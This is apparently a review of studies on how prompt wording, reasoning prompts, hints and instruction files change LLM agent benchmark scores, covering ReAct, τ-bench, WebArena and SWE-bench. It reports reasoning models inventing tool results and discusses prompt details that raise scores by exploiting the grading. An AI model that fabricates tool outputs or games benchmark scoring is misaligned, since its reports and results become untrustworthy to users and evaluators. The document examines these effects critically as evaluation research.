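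In total across the four models, agents with thoughts won nine more games on ALFWorld than agents without them, but made 16 fewer successful purchases on WebShop and answered eight fewer questions correctly on HotpotQA. Zhou and colleagues suggest that household chores require setting subgoals and tracking what the agent has done, while shopping is a series of simple decisions that deliberation only slows down. Their claim that act-only prompting improved WebShop results for both kinds of model is too strong, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse without its thoughts. Thoughts also don't always hurt on WebShop, since PaLM gained about ten points from them there in 2022.

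On ALFWorld, the exemplars affected scores far more than the thoughts did. When Zhou and colleagues removed the exemplars, five models' scores fell by 18 to 84 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 89.1% to 5.5%. On WebShop, two of the five models scored higher without exemplars.

### A forced thought on customer-service tasks

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested how thoughts affect agents that call tools natively. One group of agents had to use a "think" tool before every step, and the other group didn't have it. The tool, an idea from Anthropic, stores a note in the agent's own context and does nothing else. The tasks came from the retail and airline halves of τ-bench and from ToolSandbox, where Li and colleagues counted a score above 90 as a success. Each agent tried each task three times.

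| Change in success rate with a forced thought (points) | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.3 | −8.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −7.8 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | −5.2 | −8.7 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −7.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.9 | −4.7 | −1.0 |

Success rates fell in 10 of the 15 cases. Individual airline changes are hard to trust because, with 50 tasks and three attempts at each, the unpaired margin of error is about 11 points. The pattern was steadier on the 115 retail tasks, where four of the five models lost between 4 and 8 points. On the phone tasks, the changes were small and went both ways, which fits what Lu and colleagues found with ReAct.

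Li and colleagues attribute the losses to thoughts that the customer never sees. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. The agent without the think tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with the tool noted the request privately, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule.

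To test this explanation, the researchers took failed attempts by thinking agents on tasks that the same model had solved at least once without the tool. They went back to the customer's last decision before the agent first changed the database, and rewrote the agent's message to include facts from the successful attempt. This corrected the agent's first change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they padded the message with extra words and 6.5% when they added the agent's own private thoughts. So some of the failures seem to come from missing information. But the attempts ended in success about as often with the added facts (20.3%) as with padding (19.0%), so most of those recoveries probably came from giving the agent another try.

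The study also tested a prompt without the think tool that told the model to reason about the conversation and plan its next move before replying. This was the study's closest equivalent to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Across the retail and airline tasks combined, GPT-4o's score rose from 57.8% to 60.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 64.6% to 64.4%.

### Plain questions

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, covers questions that models answer without tools. It describes large gains from chain-of-thought prompting on symbolic and logical problems and negligible gains on questions that mostly need knowledge or common sense. For newer models, though, the size of the gain depends heavily on how the experimenter gets the model to answer without reasoning for the baseline.

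In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step prompting with two baselines in which the model was meant to answer without reasoning. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room to reason. They ran both on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning switched off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, prompting the model to think step by step raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one.

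The gap arises because the model often worked through the problem anyway. When Ariel and colleagues asked for the answer alone, 79% of its replies ran past 16 tokens, and every long reply in the sample they checked contained a reasoning step. Suppose that long replies are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. If w is the share of long replies, then

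gain over the requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over the forced baseline

For Qwen4-Max, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It also worked fairly well across 29 smaller models on mathematics, but it failed on HotpotQA, where long replies often contain only a long name.

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons of reasoning prompts with direct answers and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off, so a small gain from "think step by step" on one of them is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

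*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) introduces a prompt that makes reasoning models skip their long thinking phase. When both were allowed enough attempts, models given this prompt were at least as likely to get at least one attempt right as models that used the thinking phase. This measure is generous for agents, which may not be able to undo a wrong booking and try again.

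The baseline problem probably affects agents too, and the examples in a prompt may make it better or worse. When Ariel and colleagues added five example questions to the prompt for grade-school mathematics problems, with answers but no working, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The act-only prompts of 2022 contained examples showing only actions, which may have suppressed spontaneous reasoning in the same way. A short instruction such as ToolSandbox's contains no examples, so it cannot suppress reasoning this way.

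### Built-in reasoning on and off

Some models still have a switch, so experimenters can compare the same model with and without its trained reasoning while the prompt stays the same. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, did this for nine open-weight models, sending each of them 1,952 requests that involved a catalogue of 157 medical-imaging and biomedical tools. The model had to pick the right tool and fill in the values the user had given, or decline if no tool fitted. Reasoning raised the share of fully correct responses for five models and lowered it for four. The best result, 91.3%, came from Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off. (One of the nine models has no off setting, so its lowest level stood in.)

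*ToolSearcher* (2026) includes a similar comparison of three general-purpose models on finding and selecting tools. Turning on the models' native thinking improved some scores for particular scenarios but did not improve overall selection.

Neither test covers a full agent task. Tzanis and Klontzas scored only the first call and never ran the tool, so reasoning could not help the model recover from an error or adjust a plan. Long deliberation also probably helps least with decisions such as choosing a tool from a list.

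### Planning and keeping track

The usual argument for written thoughts is that they help an agent plan and remember where it is. Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld results fit this for three of their four models. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports similar benefits for two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, controlling agents that see and move through a simulated environment. Asking the models to think before each action improved perception and planning. But success fell on tasks that need precise movement, such as alignment and navigation, so the same reasoning prompt can help an agent at some moments and hurt it at others.

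A few words of reasoning can help with a single call. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, 200 requests with two to four candidate functions each. The model got 44% right with no reasoning and 64% with up to 32 tokens of reasoning. Almost all of the improvement came from choosing the right function. The model picked the wrong candidate in 30.5% of cases without reasoning and in 1.5% with it. Qi's examples suggest that reasoning helps because the model first names the method it needs, such as Heron's formula, and then picks the function that matches.

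Planning is a less convincing explanation for another large gain. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. On tasks that chain three steps, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 21.2% to 55.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps small models plan a chain of calls, but the model's tool calls fell from 1,180 to 345 over 450 tasks, fewer than one per task. When the prompt asked for the same reasoning but told the model not to use tools, the model scored 59.9%. It seems to have used the reasoning mostly to work out answers itself.

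### Redundancy with trained reasoning

The mathematics results from Ariel and colleagues are good evidence that a reasoning prompt adds little when the model already reasons, because the gain shrank by about as much as one would expect from the reasoning already in the baseline. The evidence from agent tasks is weaker because two reasoning models gave opposite results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without ReAct's thoughts on all three benchmarks, as one might expect, but DeepSeek-R1 did better with them on all three.

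Redundancy also doesn't explain why many scores fell, since a prompt that only duplicates a model's trained reasoning should leave its score unchanged. GPT-5 scored lower on retail and airline tasks when Li and colleagues made it think more, but so did GPT-4o, which has no trained reasoning to duplicate. Those losses must have another cause, perhaps the missing information that Li and colleagues describe, or that long reasoning can lead an agent to use its tools less.

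### Reasoning in place of tool calls

The clearest case of that last problem is Llama-3.3-70B in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. With the ordinary prompt, it made about 4,400 calls over 2,250 single-step tasks and scored 83.1%. When told to reason first, it described the calls it meant to make but never produced a valid one. Its score fell to 47.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored on a similar set of tasks with no tools available. Llama-3.1-8B failed in the same way, falling from 79.5% to 31.2%. These drops are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because the models' decisions never reached a tool.

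The Qwen models did much better. Qwen3-14B cut its calls from 2,211 to 1,589, and its score fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%. Many of the tasks were easy enough to do without a tool, so some of the dropped calls were unnecessary. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which the strongest trained agents thought longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. This is a correlation between models, so it doesn't show that prompting a weak agent to think longer would make it strong, but it is a reason to look at the call count and the score together.

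Reasoning models can also invent tool results. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, run as a reasoning model, scored only 16.2% on a test of correct tool calling, while ordinary models scored between 83% and 89%. These two tended to make up results when real ones were not available, and reasoning models sometimes wrote out several future steps with imagined results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.5% on the same test, so trained reasoning does not necessarily cause this problem.

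### One template per method

Lu, Zhou, Li and their colleagues each compared essentially one version of a reasoning prompt with one baseline, so their results are values of g(w) for a single w. (Li and colleagues also asked for more or less thinking, but those are different instructions, not different wordings of the same one.)

How much that matters depends on how much the gain varies with the prompt's wording, which none of the three teams measured for these agents. In the original ALFWorld tests, ReAct's score varied by 23 points across six sets of exemplars. If a ToolSandbox score varied even a tenth as much with the wording of the ReAct prompt, the largest gain there could turn into a loss. The losses on retail tasks might likewise come from the think tool's particular instructions, and Li and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this. When their prompt told agents with the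 think tool to share relevant facts with the customer, GPT-4o's score across retail and airline tasks rose from 52.3% to 57.6%, close to the 57.8% it scored without the tool.

Qi's experiment shows that chain-of-thought prompting can help or hurt the same model depending on the token limit, so testing only one limit can mislead. The prompt told the model to think step by step and use at most a given number of tokens, and the program cut the reasoning off at that limit. With a limit of 32 tokens, the model gained 20 points. With 256, it lost 19, as it went back to picking the wrong function and began inventing functions. A larger Qwen2.5 model showed the same reversal, though Phi-3-mini stayed above its baseline throughout. These are small, old models, and the numbers won't carry over to current ones.

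The baseline's wording needs the same care. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer. On grade-school mathematics, switching between versions reversed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought in 13% of pairs. Under the forced baseline, which cuts off the first reply after 16 tokens, the same rewording reversed only 1%. This cutoff is harder to apply to an agent that has to call tools, so most act-only baselines depend on how the experimenter words the prompt.

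## Tests of more detailed instructions

More detailed instructions often add facts about the task, which a reasoning prompt such as ReAct does not, so their gains can be larger and harder to interpret. An added sentence might state a refund rule that the agent could not have guessed. It might tell the agent how to work, for example by running tests before it finishes. Or it might reveal how the benchmark scores answers, for example that some tasks are impossible and the agent should say so. Each of these can raise the score without making it a better measure of what the agent can do.

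### Anthropic's "think" tool

In 2025, Anthropic reported large gains on τ-bench from its "think" tool, the same note-taking tool that Li and colleagues later forced their agents to use. Here the agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could use it or ignore it. Anthropic scored the results with pass^k, a measure that Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If c out of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

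C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose three out of five attempts succeed. Then pass^1 is 3/5. There are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts, and both succeeded in three of them, so pass^2 is 0.3. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, while pass^k falls. For customer service, where a wrong booking may be final, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

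Anthropic compared four conditions on the airline tasks. Extended thinking is Claude's built-in reasoning, which at the time happened before the model began its response.

| Airline tasks | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Think tool alone | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
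| Think tool with airline prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |

The tool alone raised pass^1 by 7.2 points. Adding a prompt written for the airline tasks raised it by another 18.0, so over 70% of the total gain appeared only with the prompt. At pass^5, the agent solved five of the 50 tasks on every attempt both with and without the tool, compared with 17 when it had the tool and the prompt. Anthropic says the improvements from the tool held up to k = 5, but that is true only with the prompt.

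The pass^2 column also helps show how much of the tool's 7.2-point gain could be noise. An attempt with success chance p has variance p − p², which averages over tasks to pass^1 minus pass^2. That gives 0.126 for the baseline and 0.150 for the tool alone. With 250 attempts in each condition, the 95% margin for the difference is 1.96 × √((0.126 + 0.150)/250), or about 6.5 points. The tool's own gain is only slightly larger than this margin on these 50 tasks, and applying the result to other airline requests would add uncertainty. The 18-point gain from adding the prompt is well outside its margin.

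The text of the same report gives different figures, 0.370 for the baseline and 0.570 for the tool with the prompt. That is a relative improvement of 54%, while the table implies 76%. Anthropic doesn't explain the mismatch, but the figures in the text probably come from a separate, smaller set of runs. Every score in the table fits 250 attempts, five at each of 50 tasks. No whole number of successes out of 250 gives 0.370 or 0.570, but 74 and 114 out of 200 do. The gain is large in both sources, 20 points in the text and 25 in the table, but only the table covers all four conditions.

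### The missing condition

Anthropic listed no test of the airline prompt without the tool. The prompt contains examples of how to reason about customer requests and an instruction to use the tool to list the relevant rules before acting or replying. The examples might have raised the score on their own, or only because the tool gave the model a place to apply them.

Let s(tool, prompt) be the score, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The total gain is then

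s(1,1) − s(0,0) = [s(1,0) − s(0,0)] + [s(0,1) − s(0,0)] + interaction

where the interaction is whatever the combination adds beyond the two separate effects. In points, this becomes 25.2 = 7.2 + [s(0,1) − 33.2] + interaction. The published data only show that the last two terms add up to 18.0. If the prompt alone had scored 58.4%, an agent with the prompt would have had no use for the tool. If it had scored 33.2%, the prompt would have been useless without the tool. The table is compatible with both.

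The missing test would need only a small change to the prompt, to ask the model to list the rules in its ordinary output. The closest test is Li and colleagues' reasoning prompt without the tool, but it had no airline examples and they used other models.

Extended thinking scored 41.2%, against 58.4% for the tool, but it was also tested without the airline prompt. The two results therefore reflect different instructions as well as different ways of reasoning. Anthropic has since added a note to the report recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved, but the note includes no new scores.

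The tool's effects were smaller outside the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, it raised pass^1 from 0.783 to 0.812 without any extra prompt. Anthropic also tested a version on SWE-bench, where coding agents resolve real issues from public software projects and hidden tests check their code. It found an average improvement of 1.6%, based on 30 samples with the tool and 144 without. Yao and colleagues had added a "think" function in their τ-bench experiments and saw no improvement. They suggested that the models lacked training in this kind of reasoning.

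According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. When the answer key is wrong, an agent can pass only by making the same mistake. Nobody has published how much of the 18-point gain came from the other 26 tasks, and Anthropic doesn't say which tasks it used to optimise the prompt.

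### Rules that an agent cannot guess

Anthropic included the airline's rules in the system prompt in all four conditions, so the added prompt mostly concerned how to apply them. Yao and colleagues tested two models without the rules on both parts of τ-bench, and GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell.

| pass^1 (%) | Airline, with policy | Airline, without | Retail, with policy | Retail, without |
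|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 10.8 | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.8 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 14.5 |

Retail scores fell much less than GPT-4o's airline score because the shop's rules are closer to common sense. Yao and colleagues think GPT-3.5-Turbo's airline score fell so little because the model already couldn't process the complicated rules. Its score was also near 10%, so it had little room to fall.

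The airline results are a good argument for including the policy in the benchmark. GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 22.4 points with the policy but by only 1.2 points without it, because both models then had to guess at baggage allowances and cancellation windows. Including the policy raised the score and let the benchmark distinguish a model that could follow complex rules from one that couldn't.

Hejman (2025), in *Tau² Benchmark*, asked Claude to rewrite the telecom policy from τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, so that a smaller model could follow it more easily. The new version had numbered steps, decision trees, exact tool names and reminders to check again after each fix. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 55% to 67.5%, a relative increase that Hejman reports as 22%.

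The test used 20 tasks with two attempts at each, so the 12.5-point gain is five more successes in 40 attempts. The margin of error, calculated as before, is about 18 points either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The rise in pass^2 from 0.4 to 0.5 means that the agent succeeded on both attempts at two more tasks. Hejman mistakenly takes it to mean that retries became more effective.

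Even if the gain is real, the rewrite may have changed more than the layout. Claude's summary of its changes mentions common combinations of problems, along with their solutions, and a list of typical AI mistakes. If those weren't in the original policy, the new version contained extra advice as well as clearer steps. Hejman didn't test the new version on telecom tasks outside the original 20.

### A hint that some tasks are impossible

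*WebArena* (2023) is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a shop's phone number when the site doesn't list one, and the agent passes these by saying that they can't be done. The standard prompt tells the agent to stop if it believes the task is impossible, an instruction the paper calls the unachievable hint.

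In the paper's error analysis, GPT-4 with this hint wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. A second test removed the hint. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, all with chain-of-thought prompting.

| | Feasible tasks solved (of 776) | Impossible tasks passed (of 36) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with hint | 67 | 28 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4, without | 101 | 16 | 14.4% |
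| GPT-3.5, with hint | 50 | 21 | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5, without | 47 | 3 | 6.2% |

Removing one instruction raised GPT-4's score by 2.7 points and lowered GPT-3.5's by 2.6, widening the gap between them from about 3 points to more than 8. Without it, GPT-4 solved 34 more feasible tasks but failed to recognise 12 more impossible ones. GPT-3.5's results on feasible tasks hardly changed, but it stopped recognising most of the impossible ones.

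*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) reports a similar drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 8.87% with the hint to 6.36% without. These results may come from the same runs as the WebArena paper's rather than from a replication, because two other figures in those rows, 6.44% and 6.06%, are identical to that paper's scores for GPT-3.5 on feasible tasks.

Whether the hint helps GPT-4 depends on how many impossible tasks the benchmark contains. It cost GPT-4 about 4.4 points on feasible tasks and gained it 33.3 points on impossible ones. If u is the share of impossible tasks, the hint breaks even when

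33.3 × u = 4.4 × (1 − u)

or when u is about 12%. WebArena's share is 4.4%. If one task in six had been impossible, the same hint would have raised GPT-4's score, even though the model and its behaviour were the same. This is a good sign that part of the hint's effect comes from its fit with the scoring. An agent that declared every task impossible without visiting a single page would also score 4.4% on WebArena, not far below the 5.05% of Google's text-bison-001.

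The hint also affects comparisons between prompting methods. For GPT-3.5, adding chain-of-thought reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points with the hint and by about 1.1 without it. About a third of the 2.3-point gain came from recognising more impossible tasks.

### OpenAI's agent reminders

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, recommends adding reminders to every agent prompt that tell the model to keep going until it has solved the problem and to look things up with its tools instead of guessing. A third, optional reminder tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. OpenAI says the three reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench issues, by "close to 20%".

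OpenAI's 20% figure is hard to use because the guide doesn't say whether it means 20 percentage points or a 20% relative increase, and doesn't include the baseline prompt or the number of runs. If the final score was the 55% that the guide reports for GPT-4.1, the starting score was about 35% in the first case and 46% in the second. The guide gives a separate figure of 4% for explicit planning, so most of the gain probably came from the reminders to persist and to use tools. This is plausible for an agent benchmark, where a model that stops after one message to ask for more details fails the task.

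These reminders are instructions about how to work, and a developer could use them in a real product. OpenAI's full prompt for SWE-bench also makes claims about the task. It says that the model already has everything it needs and can definitely solve the problem without the internet, and that "there are additional hidden tests that must also pass". It also names insufficient testing as the most common cause of failure on this type of task. A user with a real bug can't promise that it is solvable from the files at hand. WebArena's hint encouraged the agent to give up when a task looked impossible, while OpenAI's prompt rules out giving up because every issue in SWE-bench Verified has a known fix.

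OpenAI still generally advises developers to be specific. Its guidance for GPT-5.5 tells them to give coding agents explicit test expectations and acceptance criteria, and to say when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

### Instruction files in code repositories

Developers now often put standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a task. These files typically describe the project's layout, tools and conventions. According to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), more than 60,000 public repositories have one.

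Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no instruction files for agents, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried each task once without a file and once with an AI-generated file. It also tried each new task once with the developers' file.

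Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files also increased costs by 20% and 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. Modern agents can search a repository, so an overview gives them little that they couldn't find themselves.

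The new benchmark's detailed task descriptions may have made the files look less useful. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each one into a standard description, with sections for expected behaviour and detailed specifications. An agent with such a complete description has less to learn from a general file. The score also counts only whether tests pass, while many of the conventions in these files cover things that tests don't check.

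Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with more repetition. Claude Code tried 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three attempts per task under each of three conditions: no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of topic pages that the agent could consult. Claude Code's success rates were 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6%, respectively, and Codex's were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. Neither set of differences was significant, but Khatri estimates that the study would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

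Khatri also examined near misses, in which the agent failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one case, the accepted solution refreshed login tokens before they expired, while the agent's code retried after a failure. This shows a lack of skill only if the task description asked for early refreshing.

The most useful effect in this study was saved time, which doesn't appear in the scores but is the kind of benefit developers write these files for. One repository's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without any file, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the topic pages. It finished about 24% sooner with either the file or the topic pages. Khatri found this after the fact, on five tasks and with only one of the two agents, so it needs follow-up.

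### SWE-bench issues as short requests

Other researchers have removed detail instead. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-bench issues with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. The writer only stated the problem, sometimes with a little extra context, in 88% of the requests and 7% of the SWE-bench issues.

One study made shorter, more casual versions of 381 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, after using a model to sort each issue's sentences by the kind of information they held. The code and hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models tried each version three times, and all seven scored lower on the short requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and 6.4 on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

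To find out which details mattered, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time for four of the models. For bug fixes, they started with all the information and took away miscellaneous details, then the software environment, then the steps to reproduce the bug. These three cuts together cost only 1.8 points. Removing the description of what the program should do instead cost another 8.0 points, and the drop was significant for all four models. For feature requests, removing the reason for the request cost 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model. Rewriting the full issues in a casual style while keeping the information had no significant effect. (Paraphrases that keep the detail constant are a separate test, which other researchers have run on whole agent tasks.)

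These results agree well with those for repository files. An agent can identify its software environment by running a command, and it can often work out how to reproduce a bug by reading the code, so telling it these things adds little, but it can't look up what the user wants.

Kim and colleagues also stress that the short requests changed the ranking of models, with MiMo V2.5 Pro overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. The evidence for the new ranking is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that scores fell. MiMo went from 1.0 point behind to 0.5 ahead, a shift of 1.5 points, but the paper reports a significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

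An agent may also score lower on a short request either because it failed to work out what any sensible developer would have understood, or because it chose a reasonable fix that the hidden tests reject. A real user could clarify the request by answering a question, but the agents in this experiment had nobody to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses a similar design, pairing full SWE-bench Verified issues with vaguer versions, to study agents that can interact with a user. It starts from full issues because researchers have no verified specification to compare with when an issue was vague to begin with.

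### Detail that improves the measurement

Vague task descriptions are common even in carefully prepared benchmarks. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose creators had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. In 29 of the 113 tasks, the prompt omitted at least one requirement that most otherwise successful models missed. Adding detail can help, but too much can give away the solution.

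Hidden tests often call a new function by name, so an agent that writes a correct function under a different name fails, even though the task didn't specify the name. To prevent this without giving away too much of the solution, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes hints that cover only the names shared by the solution and the tests. For each one, the hint gives the name, its kind, the file it belongs in and the arguments it takes. For a task about language settings in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the hint gives the function's name, get_best_parsable_locale, and where to put it. A fuller version also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, which together reveal much of the solution.

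The paper tried different amounts of detail with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Hint | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7 (10.3%) |
| Names only | 15 (22.1%) |
| Full declarations | 20 (29.4%) |
| Declarations and descriptions of behaviour | 49 (72.1%) |

The benefit of declarations seems fairly reliable, at least on this benchmark. They also raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 55.9% to 73.5% and MiniMax M2.5's from 2.9% to 14.7%. The jump to 72.1% is less reliable. In another comparison, DeepSeek got the same kinds of information in a different layout and solved 19 tasks instead of 49. Luna solved 39 with the descriptions and 50 without them. The paper cautions against comparing the two layouts directly, and each figure comes from a single run, but a 30-task gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The descriptions' content is stronger evidence that they leak the solution,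 since the model that wrote them was given the reference code.

The reasoning behind these hints applies to other benchmarks too. If an agent could do everything the user asked and still fail because the instructions omit a detail, adding that detail makes the score a better measure of ability. Examples include the airline's cancellation rules, the function names that tests require and, for most bug reports, a statement of what the program should do. However, the instructions must not give away a decision that the task is supposed to test. A benchmark of how well agents infer what users want should omit some of these details, but then its grader needs to accept every reasonable interpretation.

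Some instructions tell an agent how to work, such as to run the tests or list the relevant rules, which a capable agent could do without being told. Anthropic's airline prompt and OpenAI's three reminders are mostly of this kind. Adding such instructions can show what a model achieves with good guidance, which is useful to a developer who plans to provide the same guidance. It doesn't make the score a more accurate measure of the model alone, and a comparison between methods is fair only if the baseline is tuned just as carefully.

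Prompt details that exploit the scoring make the measurement worse because they can raise the score without making the agent more useful. A sentence that exploits the scoring can also give good advice. Telling an agent about hidden tests may lead it to check unusual cases, which would also help a real user. Telling it that every problem is solvable helps on SWE-bench Verified, if at all, because the problems were selected to be solvable.

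## Format and wording tests on single answers and single tool calls

The hints and reminders in the previous section gave the agent new information or told it how to work. A new layout or a paraphrase does neither, so ideally it would leave the score unchanged. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on single questions and single tool calls, which take little compute to repeat under dozens of wordings.

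### Formats and paraphrases

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early figures on the effect of layout alone. It uses a set of rules to generate prompt formats. A format consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules vary the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of labels and the numbering of answer options, so "(A)" might become "[A]" or a Roman numeral. The solved examples in the prompt stay the same.

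The researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the gap between the best and worst format reached 76 points, but the average gap across tasks and models was about 10 points and the median was 7.5. They tested GPT-3.5 on 320 formats and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

Some of the gap between the best and worst formats is always due to chance. If ten formats were equally good and each scored about 50% on its own 1,000 questions, the expected gap would still be about 5 points. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format, which reduces the effect of chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all of a typical gap. The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led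 by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote paraphrases for 25 tasks, and an annotator removed the bad ones, leaving well over a hundred per task on average. The team then ranked up to 16 models under each paraphrase and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. In one case, changing just the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

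Mizrahi and colleagues report that a model called T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. They chose that pair of paraphrases because its rankings disagreed the most, and a typical task had more than 10,000 pairs. Each score also came from only 100 test items, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points for a score near 50%, so models with similar scores would often swap places by chance. Chance doesn't explain all of the differences, though, because the choice of paraphrase had a statistically significant effect on 21 of the 25 tasks.

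### Rigid graders

The grading in these two studies gave no credit for a correct answer in an unexpected form. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the listed answers the model assigned the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on their harder tasks. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such grading.

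Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differ in the instruction, the option labels and the form of the answer. One template specifies the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", another specifies "Option [choice]", and a third ends with "Response:". They graded the models in two ways. The conventional grader for multiple choice compared the probabilities of the options. The other grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's written answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

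With the conventional grader, Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. With the judge, Gemma 2 averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across templates, so all 12 scores were within about 2.5 points of each other. The models' rankings under different templates also correlated more strongly on average with the judge than with the conventional grader.

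| Benchmark | Conventional grader | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

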